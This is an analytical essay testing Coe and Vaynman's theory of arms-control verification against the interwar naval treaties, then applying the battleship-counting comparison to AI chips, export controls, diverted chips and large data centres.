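Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals arm when they could usually agree on the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the money. The common explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a government can remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, so the question becomes why governments refuse.

They answer that an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see where the country is weak. A deal therefore has to let the rival see enough to notice cheating, but not so much that it would do better to attack, or to build against the weak points, than to keep the deal. If the rival's own intelligence is already good enough to notice cheating, nobody needs inspectors, and revealing too much is not a problem.

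With inspectors, the condition that weighs the chance of detection against the temptation to cheat still applies, at a higher chance of detection. A second condition joins it:

1 + δ*W* − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*C*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

As before, δ is the discount factor, *k* the cost of cheating and λ the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period. The disputed good is worth 1 in each period, so the right side is its value over all time. *W* is what the inspecting state could expect from a war or an arms race that it began using what the inspectors had learned. *N* is what the inspected state could expect once it had the forbidden weapon, and *C* is what it could expect if the deal collapsed before then. The left side is the total the two states would get by abandoning the deal. If it exceeds the right side, no division of the good will satisfy both states.

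Only *W* rises as inspections become more intrusive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, which makes the right side 10, and that *k* and λ are both 0.1, *N* is 6 and *C* is 4. The deal then survives as long as *W* is no more than about 5.9. If the inspecting state could have expected 5 without inspections, inspections can raise that by about 18 per cent before the deal fails. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, *W* would not rise at all, and a deal would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

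According to Coe and Vaynman, the powers could limit battleships because they could check compliance without inspectors, who might have exposed military secrets. A later case also supports their theory. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit similar missiles in the SALT I talks, after satellites had made silos easy to count. The Soviet missile force had also grown in between, so satellites probably weren't the only reason for the agreement.

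### Armies and air forces

Land forces were hard to count because a trained reservist is a civilian until the government calls him up. British officials wrote in 1921 that they had to regard every German of military age as a potential soldier. They also worried about France, where conscription could move skilled mechanics from civilian trades into the air force in an emergency. Aerial photographs could show roughly how many aircraft a rival had in service, but not its reserves or how fast its factories could expand in a war.

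Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have done better, citing the Allied supervision of Germany. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's 1968 study also found that the inspectors and military attachés measured German violations with "remarkable accuracy". But Germany kept committing violations, and detecting them did little good when nobody was willing to act. The inspectors could only report, and the sanction available to their governments was to occupy German territory, which Britain often thought out of proportion to the offence.

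The 1968 study goes further and finds no meaningful link between how closely a treaty was supervised and how well its members kept it. Countries mostly kept the treaties they had negotiated and broke the ones that victors had imposed. The lack of a link is weaker evidence against inspections than it looks, because the victors put inspectors where they expected cheating.

Britain would not accept similar inspections at home for fear of exposing how weak its stocks were, and France would not accept limits on land and air forces without inspections. This fits the theory well. For aircraft, officials also named civilian factories as the obstacle, which supports it further. The case is less clear for armies, because French governments used the fear of a German revival to hold off public pressure for disarmament, and they might well have refused to cut the army even if everyone could have counted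 it perfectly.

Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have made mechanised armies easy to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Any lorry factory an attaché saw would then have been a breach. Mechanised armies were therefore hard to count partly because governments were unlikely to give up lorries to make counting easier.

### Why the cruiser conference failed

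Cruisers allow a cleaner test, because they were no easier to see in 1930, when negotiators succeeded in limiting them, than in 1927, when negotiators failed. In February 1927 President Coolidge invited the other Washington powers to extend their limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August without reaching an agreement.

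Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, describes the dispute from the American side. The Americans proposed cruiser totals of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 tons for Japan. The British wanted to divide cruisers into heavy and light and strictly limit only the heavy ones. They claimed 70 to 75 cruisers of all kinds, which Admiral Jones, an American delegate, put at 600,000 tons.

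These numbers reflected each country's geography. Britain had trade routes across the world and bases along them, so it wanted many ships and could manage with small ones. If 300,000 tons had been divided among 70 ships, they would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each, under half the permitted maximum. The United States had few bases abroad and wanted large ships with a long range. Its officers also pointed out that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships that could be converted into cruisers. Each side's proposal would therefore have restricted the kind of fleet the other needed.

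Braisted records no delegate objecting that a rival could hide cruisers. Measurement did cause trouble over battleships. Five years after signing the treaty, the British revealed that their capital ships came to about 604,000 tons by the treaty's own standard, some 45,000 more than its list gave.

Coe and Vaynman's theory does not easily explain the failure at Geneva, because it predicts a deal whenever rivals can watch each other well enough. All three governments wanted some limit, and the British Admiralty had been secretly preparing proposals for its own conference, according to Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*. But before Britain had replied to Coolidge, its foreign secretary noted that he thought the 5:5:3 ratio "unacceptable" for ships not yet limited. By the end, most British ministers thought a breakdown was a lesser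 evil than the American terms.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, how the two sides divide the benefits of a deal does not matter, as long as there are some. At Geneva the dispute was entirely about the division. A defender of the model could reply that none of the deals on offer would have left Britain better off than no deal. This may be true, but it explains the outcome by what governments wanted rather than what they could see.

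### The yardstick

Congress responded to the failure by paying for more cruisers. By February 1929 the United States had 33 built, under construction or authorised, of which 23 were heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns. That month Jones suggested a formula for comparing different kinds of ships, and in April the American delegate at the League of Nations' disarmament talks publicly proposed one. The formula, known as the yardstick, would adjust a cruiser's tonnage for its age and guns.

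The Americans could not agree on the adjustments even among themselves. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one, because the smaller gun fired faster and was as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser was worth 60 per cent of its original value after twenty years, while the General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, said 50 per cent. If the factors are multiplied together, a 20-year-old cruiser of 7,000 tons with 6-inch guns counts as 4,032 tons on Jones's figures and 3,360 with the Board's allowance for age. Over twenty such ships the difference is 13,440 tons, more than the tonnage of a heavy cruiser.

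The United States and Britain never came to share the yardstick as a measure. The League's talks adjourned without discussing it, and Time magazine reported that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it. That summer the Americans used their own versions to judge British offers without telling the British the values. At the London conference Jones admitted that he might have invented the yardstick, after Secretary of State Henry Stimson had remarked on its "futility".

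The two sides reached agreement by haggling. By September 1929 the British had come down to 50 cruisers, 15 of them heavy. They would allow the Americans no more than 18 heavy cruisers, fearing that a higher number would lead Japan to ask for more too. The General Board wanted 21. In January 1930 the American delegation traded the three extra ships for an increase in its allowance of new light cruisers from 35,000 tons to 70,000. At that rate, a ton of light cruiser was worth about 0.86 of a ton of heavy cruiser, well below Jones's 0.96.

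| Cruisers allowed in 1930 | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (guns above 6.1 inches) | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| Light | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Total | 323,500 tons | 339,000 tons | 208,850 tons |

Britain got more tonnage and the United States got more heavy ships, and both governments could call this parity. The yardstick probably helped by making it respectable to treat unequal fleets as equal.

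The negotiators changed more between the Geneva and London conferences than the cruisers did. After Geneva, the governments concluded that naval specialists could not reach agreement and should only advise, according to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*. President Hoover and his officials pressed the General Board for a whole day in September 1929 until it accepted the British total that evening. An American senator and a Japanese delegate settled Japan's share in private, apparently without consulting the American naval staff. Every member of the General Board later testified against the treaty.

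### Why Japan left

Battleships were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922. But at the last London conference, which opened in December 1935, Japan demanded that the other powers accept naval parity before discussing anything else. They refused, and Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. According to the press report *Japan Withdraws*, its spokesman blamed their opposition to a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for all three navies. The other powers objected that equal fleets would not make them equally secure. Japan kept its whole fleet in its own waters, while the United States had two ocean coasts to defend and Britain had an empire.

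Japan's government was divided. The Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936) relayed a Tokyo newspaper's report that the Foreign Office wanted to keep trying to persuade the other countries, while the navy wanted an early break. The navy had long been resentful. Costlow recounts that on the day Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, Katō Kanji, a senior officer, shouted in tears that war with America had begun. By the 1930s, according to the 1968 study, the Japanese public saw the ratio as a way for the British and Americans to express their superiority. Easy counting may have made this resentment worse, since any newspaper reader could understand 5:5:3.

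Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, stress another change. In 1921 Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, was certain that Japan could not compete with American shipyards. His successors decided that those yards would not matter if American politicians lacked the will to use them. American and British leaders were confident of winning any race, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides know what each would gain or lose without a deal. In 1936 the two sides disagreed about this, so Japan could leave a treaty that it had no trouble monitoring. Coe and Vaynman, however, attribute the departure to political change in Japan.

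### Cost, American shipyards and the Pacific bargain

In 1921 Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent, and press owners campaigned against warship spending. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold in four years, and Katō Tomosaburō privately saw no chance of completing the planned fleet and wanted an excuse to scrap it. Cost explains why governments wanted to stop building, why they started with the most expensive ships, and why the limits were easy to keep, since for years the United States did not build up to them. But it does not explain why American officials cited civilian factories as their reason for leaving aircraft out of the limits.

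War-weariness also pushed governments to negotiate. Senator Borah's resolution in Congress, calling for a conference with Britain and Japan, forced President Harding to act. But the public wanted fewer weapons of every kind, so war-weariness cannot explain why governments limited only ships. Popular support for disarmament in Britain and the United States also continued after Japan left the treaties.

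American building power fits the sequence of outcomes better than any other single cause. In 1921 the United States had fifteen capital ships under construction, Harding told a friendly journalist that if the others wanted a race, America would "go to it", and Britain and Japan signed. In 1927 the United States had laid down only two of its new heavy cruisers, and Britain refused its terms. By 1930 Congress had authorised 23, and Britain had cut its claim from at least 70 cruisers to 50. In 1935 public opinion left President Roosevelt unable to threaten a building race, and Japan walked out. But there are only four cases, and the change of leaders before 1930 could explain that year's success just as well.

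Political bargains mattered too. Before the Washington conference, the General Board said that America needed a navy equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's, or equal to both together if their alliance continued. The treaty's ratio gave Britain 5 and Japan 3, so matching both would have required 8 for America. Braisted thinks the pact that replaced the alliance made the naval treaty easier to conclude, and perhaps made it possible.

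Japan accepted the ratio in return for the freeze on Pacific bases, which the General Board opposed. Without new bases in the Philippines or Guam, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, so a Japanese fleet with 60 per cent of its strength was better able to oppose it there. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes the limits on ships and bases as a joint attempt to favour the defender. The freeze is hard to explain by easy counting, because the Americans agreed to it even though they could not check the islands that Japan kept closed to their observers.

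American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams during the conference, and learned that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if pressed. This helps to explain why Hughes held out against Japan's demand for 70. The codebreaking explains the terms better than it explains why there was a deal, because the Japanese naval leadership had concluded that a lower ratio was better than an arms race it would lose.

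### Where the rivalry went

Critics object that the treaties moved the competition instead of ending it. Costlow argues that limits on battleships pushed navies into building more and better cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan came to lead the world in heavy cruiser design, and its navy intended these ships to make up for the battleships it could not have.

In the 1920s the rivalry moved mainly into cruisers, which attachés could count almost as easily as battleships. The record therefore does not support the stronger form of the objection, that limiting the weapons governments could count pushed the rivalry into weapons they could not. Negotiators had left cruiser numbers unlimited in 1922, but they closed much of that gap in 1930. The 1968 study estimates that this second treaty brought more than 70 per cent of the three largest navies' warships under control. Some rivalry did then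 move into ships too small for the treaty to limit, such as Japanese torpedo boats of under 600 tons.

Coe and Vaynman answer the general objection by arguing that the powers spent less on large warships, even as they went on arming in other ways. They give no figures for this, but the tonnage allows a rough check. By 1927 the three largest navies had 29 heavy cruisers under construction, authorised or planned, which would total 290,000 tons at the 10,000-ton maximum. Hughes's plan would have cancelled 1,079,100 tons of new capital ships, and the settlement over the *Mutsu* restored 169,000 of those, leaving about 910,000. The new cruisers therefore came to less than a third of the lost tonnage. The comparison leaves out smaller ships and aircraft, and navies would have built some of the cruisers anyway.

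In Costlow's view, arms control mostly ratifies earlier decisions. If Britain and Japan would have cancelled their battleships anyway, the treaty saved less money than its tonnage suggests, and it is not much to blame for that money going into cruisers.

### What kind of precondition

The five properties were not enough to produce agreement, even among governments that wanted a limit. The Geneva conference failed over ships that everyone could see, and Japan left the treaty system while battleships were still just as easy to count. A weapon also did not need all five properties to be limited, since the powers limited carriers and submarines too.

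Coe and Vaynman's narrower claim, that rivals need some way of checking a limit, fits these cases better. Aircraft support it, and the frozen Pacific bases are the main exception. But the cases best support the weakest reading, that countability helped. It allowed governments that already wanted to stop building battleships to do so without the inspectors that Britain and the United States refused to admit. Whether they wanted to stop, and on what terms, depended more on money, American shipyards and the political settlement in the Pacific.

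## Counting AI chips

Between the wars, rival navies could usually count each other's battleships but often misjudged their weight. AI chips pose nearly the opposite problem. A manufacturer makes hundreds of thousands of chips to one design, so anyone who buys one can measure it and know what the others can do. But the chips are hard to count, because there are millions of them and one person can carry one away.

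### Why chips look countable

AI chips cannot be copied like files, and very few firms have the equipment to make them. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the leading designers rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC both for the most advanced silicon wafers and for the packaging that joins processors to memory. There are also few large designers. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia accounted for 65.5 per cent of the computing capacity shipped by the main suppliers and Google for about 22 per cent, according to the data site Voronoi.

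Buyers are also concentrated, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. An auditor with access to the records of a dozen firms could therefore account for most of the stock of chips.

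Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that checking national inventories of AI chips could be about as manageable as checking nuclear material. Under nuclear non-proliferation treaties, governments declare how much material they hold and where. Inspectors verify these declarations, and intelligence agencies pass on tips about undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of this system, though an earlier version, focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. The argument assumes that engineers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' data, and that governments set up a modest inspection system they could expand quickly.

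Baker was writing about agreements with inspectors. Researchers have since tried to count chips without inspectors, using company accounts, customs records and court cases. Their results are a better guide to what a rival could learn on its own.

### What counts as one chip

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon, and that each Blackwell package contains two, so a customer would have counted 3 million. If a treaty limited "chips" without defining them, two governments could disagree by a factor of two about the size of the same delivery.

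The treaty would also have to define which chips are too minor to count. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming processors, although some people use them for AI. Baker's estimate that inspections would be affordable assumes that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get around the rules.

Even with an agreed definition, a simple count can mislead, as it did for ships when the *Hood* and the *Regina Elena* each counted as one. The makers listed in a table by Epoch AI shipped about 2.25 million chips in the third quarter of 2024. Nvidia's H100 and H200 made up 35 per cent of those chips but 58 per cent of their computing capacity.

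Researchers add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the maximum number of operations a chip can perform each second on 8-bit numbers, a short format common in AI work, by the same figure for the H100. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The 2.25 million chips of 2024 came to only 1.36 million H100-equivalents.

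Like standard displacement, this unit leaves out things that matter in use, such as memory and the speed of the links between chips. Epoch AI has since built a second index, for running AI agents, that includes both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity on that index grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. A cap on operations per second would not have captured this difference, which made each permitted operation about 77 per cent more useful for running agents.

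### How many there are

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips mainly because Nvidia publishes its revenue. Epoch AI splits each quarter's AI processor revenue among chip models, based on the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by an average price. Small errors in price change the count a lot. Epoch AI puts revenue from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, at about $126 billion. That is 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia's own figure was 4 million. For Blackwell, the method gave 2.54 million chips when Nvidia's figure was 3 million.

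By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and about 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI. The second figure is based on an assumed three-month lag between sale and use. Total capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which implies that roughly 14 million of the 20 million were sold in 2025.

AI chip output in the last quarter of 2025 was about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Voronoi. Quarterly output has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If this continued through 2026, about 33 million H100-equivalents would be sold that year, bringing the total sold to more than 50 million. Google's chip shipments have grown at roughly that rate, from 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to about 2 million (about 800,000 chips) in the third quarter of 2026.

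All these totals are rough. Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges mostly span a factor of two, and it is least confident in its figures for Amazon's chips. For Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, it relies on outside analysts. Its table lists exactly 100,000 chips of one Huawei model in each of the first three quarters of 2024, which looks more like a guess than a count. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it treated Oracle's chips, which lowered one of its estimates of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

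### One cluster and one battleship

A cluster is a group of chips linked to work on one job. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre held about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. A cluster of that size was 0.6 per cent of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025, while one ship was 1.4 per cent of the ships on the Washington list.

| | Share of the total | Size that would equal one battleship in 70 |
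|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, end of 2025 (16 million operating) | 1 in 160 | 230,000 H100s |
| 100,000 H100s, end of 2026 (53 million sold, if growth continued) | 1 in 530 | 760,000 H100s |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | 1 in 64 | 91,000 Blackwell chips |

The last row assumes about 2.5 H100-equivalents for each Blackwell chip, so a hidden cluster of the newest chips could have been as large a share of the world's stock as one battleship was of the battleship fleets. The same number of H100s would have been less than half that share. Battleship fleets stayed almost the same size for years, but a hidden cluster's share shrinks quickly as the total stock of chips grows, so a cheat would have to keep adding chips to hold the same advantage.

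The comparison is much less favourable for detection. Epoch AI's April correction equalled ten clusters of 100,000 H100s each. A rival relying on estimates of this quality could not detect one missing cluster from the totals alone and would have to find the building that housed it.

### Whose chips, and for how long

A warship belonged to the country whose flag it flew, but an AI chip may be owned in one country, located in a second and used by a customer in a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership and notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, many of them in other companies' data centres.

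Customs records can be used to count chips by location. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. But American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries. A treaty limit based on location would leave this rented capacity out of China's total, and one based on ownership would assign it to the cloud company's country.

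Information about China is also thinner. In an analysis of AI computing, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because they included only verified systems and much of the rest is opaque.

Nobody has written scrapping rules for chips like those in the Washington treaty. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years but does not subtract retired chips from its totals. The omission hardly matters while the stock is growing fast. Because the stock grew about 3.3 times a year, chips sold by the end of 2022 were only about 3 per cent of all those sold by the end of 2025.

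Under a cap, a government could hide chips by reporting them as scrapped. If the world held 16 million H100s and each lasted five years, owners would replace 3.2 million a year. A government that reported 3 per cent of those as scrapped but kept using them would gain nearly 100,000 chips in a year. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch owners destroy chips or collect the dead ones. The navies had to dispose of only a few dozen ships, which could be identified by name.

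### The export rules' version of tonnage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number. A chip usually performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so either figure gives the same result. The H100 scores about 15,800.

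This measure did not catch everything that mattered, and Nvidia designed a series of chips for the Chinese market around the rules.

| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic compared with an H100 | Change made for China | Treatment under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 0.32, the same as the A100 | Slower links between chips | Legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | 1, the same as the H100 | Slower links between chips | Legal until October 2023 |
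| H20 | 0.15 | Much less arithmetic | Legal from its launch in February 2024; licence required from April 2025 |
| H200 | 1 | None | Licences considered case by case from January 2026 |

The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it had both high processing performance and fast links to other chips. Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links and sold them as the A800 and H800. In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, so that sellers could not avoid the rules by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones.

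Nvidia's next chip, the H20, had a processing performance of 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400 in the new rules. The five navies had responded to their threshold in the same way, by building cruisers of about 10,000 tons. The H20 did far less arithmetic than the H100 but had faster memory, which often determines how fast a finished model runs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 960,000 H20s in 2024, equal in arithmetic to 144,000 H100s. Counting each H20 as one H100 would have overstated their arithmetic nearly sevenfold, while the official measure understated their value for running models.

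The Washington treaty kept its 10,000-ton threshold for 14 years, while the United States changed its chip rules at least three times in little more than three years, once to allow more powerful chips. Under the January 2026 rule, the government considers licences for chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. The United States can change its threshold at any time because no other government has to agree. A treaty threshold would be harder to change, which is a problem when chips improve every year.

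The H200 policy also requires applicants to show that sales to China will not reduce the supply available to American customers. To test this, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* converts numbers of chips into the wafers, packaging and memory needed to make them. The same method can check an estimate of chips sold, because every chip needs memory. Memory limits Huawei in particular, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of gun mountings limited the number of British battleships in much the same way. A rival could therefore learn a lot about how many chips China makes by counting memory.

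### How many chips went astray

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of the export rules by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for undetected cases. Its central guess is that a quarter of cases are detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

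The other calculation starts from the market inside China. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. After allowing for buyers who import chips without a dealer, it gives about 700,000 chips.

Earlier estimates are of similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its overall estimate was 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled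 its market calculation on CNAS's method.

Trade records are a more independent check because two governments record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it does not show how many of the servers contained AI chips.

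If one battleship is taken as equivalent to one seventieth of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, then between one and about six battleships' worth of chips were diverted to China. No interwar navy is known to have hidden even one battleship from the others. Unlike those navies, Chinese buyers were evading a foreign government's ban and had made no promise to declare what they bought. But a treaty would have to start from a declaration of what each side already held. Legal imports and domestic production had given China about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and with the diverted chips its total could have been between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. The United States could not have told an honest declaration from one that left out several large clusters.

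### Registers and location checks

Sellers already do some of the checking that a register would require. Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation of one $120 million order because of its size. Epoch AI, citing press reports, describes a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's sites covered only about 86,000. World totals could not have shown this gap. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, but they amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 100,000-chip cluster in the comparison with battleships.

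ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless sellers have to check who their customers are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

Such a check can work by timing. A trusted computer sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip sold to a customer in Europe is not in East Asia. It cannot locate a chip whose owner has disconnected it, though a register would show that the chip had stopped responding. The check works only on chips whose makers build in the feature,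 so China would have to agree to include Huawei's.

Location checks of this kind would make an agreement much more like Baker's model than the Washington treaty. Baker proposes several layers of checks to detect chips going to undeclared sites, chips already running there, and tampering with chips at known sites. Each layer needs cooperation from the chipmaker or the country under inspection.

### The same chip for both purposes

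Even the quickest conversion of a cargo ship into an aircraft carrier took about three months. Operators of an AI chip can use it to answer customers' questions in the morning and to help plan an air campaign in the afternoon, just by loading different software. A limit on military chips would therefore mean very little unless it covered civilian chips too.

Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors low on distinguishability and high on integration, the combination they consider least promising for arms control. They offer the scores only as an illustration, and leave semiconductors out of their dataset because a component cannot be a weapon by itself. They also warn against reading too much into such cases, since governments had little to gain from limiting these technologies anyway. Their category covers every semiconductor, including the ones in washing machines. AI chips are much easier to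 tell from other chips than this suggests, by their price, memory and processing performance. But an observer cannot tell which AI chips are doing military work.

Inspectors met a similar problem in Germany after 1919. The Allies told them to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery made specially for war material, but many machines served both purposes. Nuclear inspectors largely avoid this question by counting all nuclear material, including fuel for power stations. However, that material normally needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can look for that processing, whereas chips can switch from civilian to military work without any such step.

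A limit on battleships saved governments money, but a limit on every chip would reduce the income of companies that governments want to see grow. Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in $115 billion in the year to January 2025. The powers of the 1920s faced a similar choice with lorries and commercial aircraft, and they did not limit them.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons to which governments can apply "count-and-cap verification logic". They describe AI as a general-purpose capability and say countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, engineers and electricity. They add that one model can draft a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design in a day "with no inspectable change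 in inventory". According to the paper, Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the authors.

The objection is strong against any limit on what chips are used for. It is weaker against a limit on their total number, which would not require knowing what each chip was doing, just as the Washington treaty limited battleships without tracking what they did. Such a cap would be expensive and would probably need inspectors, but the objection does not show that it is impossible. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny chips to China, which also requires knowing where chips go, and they concede that current enforcement misses some. Leaks do less damage to their policy than they would to a treaty. A ban that lets 660,000 chips through still slows China down if it stops several million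 others, whereas under a mutual cap each side would have to decide whether the other's missing chips were a reason to leave the treaty.

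## Data centres and chip factories: the large and visible parts of AI

A rival who cannot count AI chips can look for the data centres that hold them or the factories that make them. Both are large, expensive and fixed in place, so either might be the closest equivalent in AI to a battleship under construction.

### The largest sites

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, could draw about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

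Few sites come close to this size. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, which together had an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that site's capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If sales kept growing at their recent rate, that would be about 2 per cent of all the capacity sold by the end of 2026, a larger share than one battleship had of the Washington list.

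Electricity also limits where such sites can go. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of American generating capacity and 2.5 per cent of China's, but 90 per cent of Britain's. A rival would therefore need to watch only a few countries closely.

A treaty limit on the size of a site would become outdated much faster than the limit on battleships. The power of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a limit set slightly above today's largest site would start to restrict new sites within a year. Growth may be slowing. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, while the recent trend would give more than 3,000. But the list includes only projects where construction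 has started, so it may leave out larger sites that will be running by then.

A treaty would also have to define what counts as one site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and have the same hardware owner or operator. The buildings do not have to be connected. Under that rule, a company could turn one site into two by moving a building a few kilometres.

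How power is measured can change the ranking, much as American and British tons did. Epoch AI's figures cover computing hardware but not cooling. To estimate a whole site's demand, Epoch normally multiplies them by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others. If those ratios hold, New Carlisle needs about 1,240 megawatts in total and Colossus 2 about 1,320, which makes Colossus 2 the larger site.

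### How long they take to build

| What was built | Work began | In operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (100,000 H100s in an existing factory) | 2024 | 2024 | 4 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (946 megawatts) | February 2025 | By August 2026 | Under 18 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, Inner Mongolia (first building, 42 megawatts) | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 |
| The same site at 170 megawatts | October 2023 | August 2026 | 34 |
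| TSMC's first factory in Arizona | 2021 | Late 2024 | More than 40 |
| *Yamato* | November 1937 | December 1941 | 49 |

Most data centres take less time to build than a battleship did. The sites that Epoch AI follows take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The fastest builders started with existing buildings. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, filled a closed Electrolux appliance factory with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The company's Colossus 2 also grew around an existing building. It reached 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable projects by other companies took around 15 months, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

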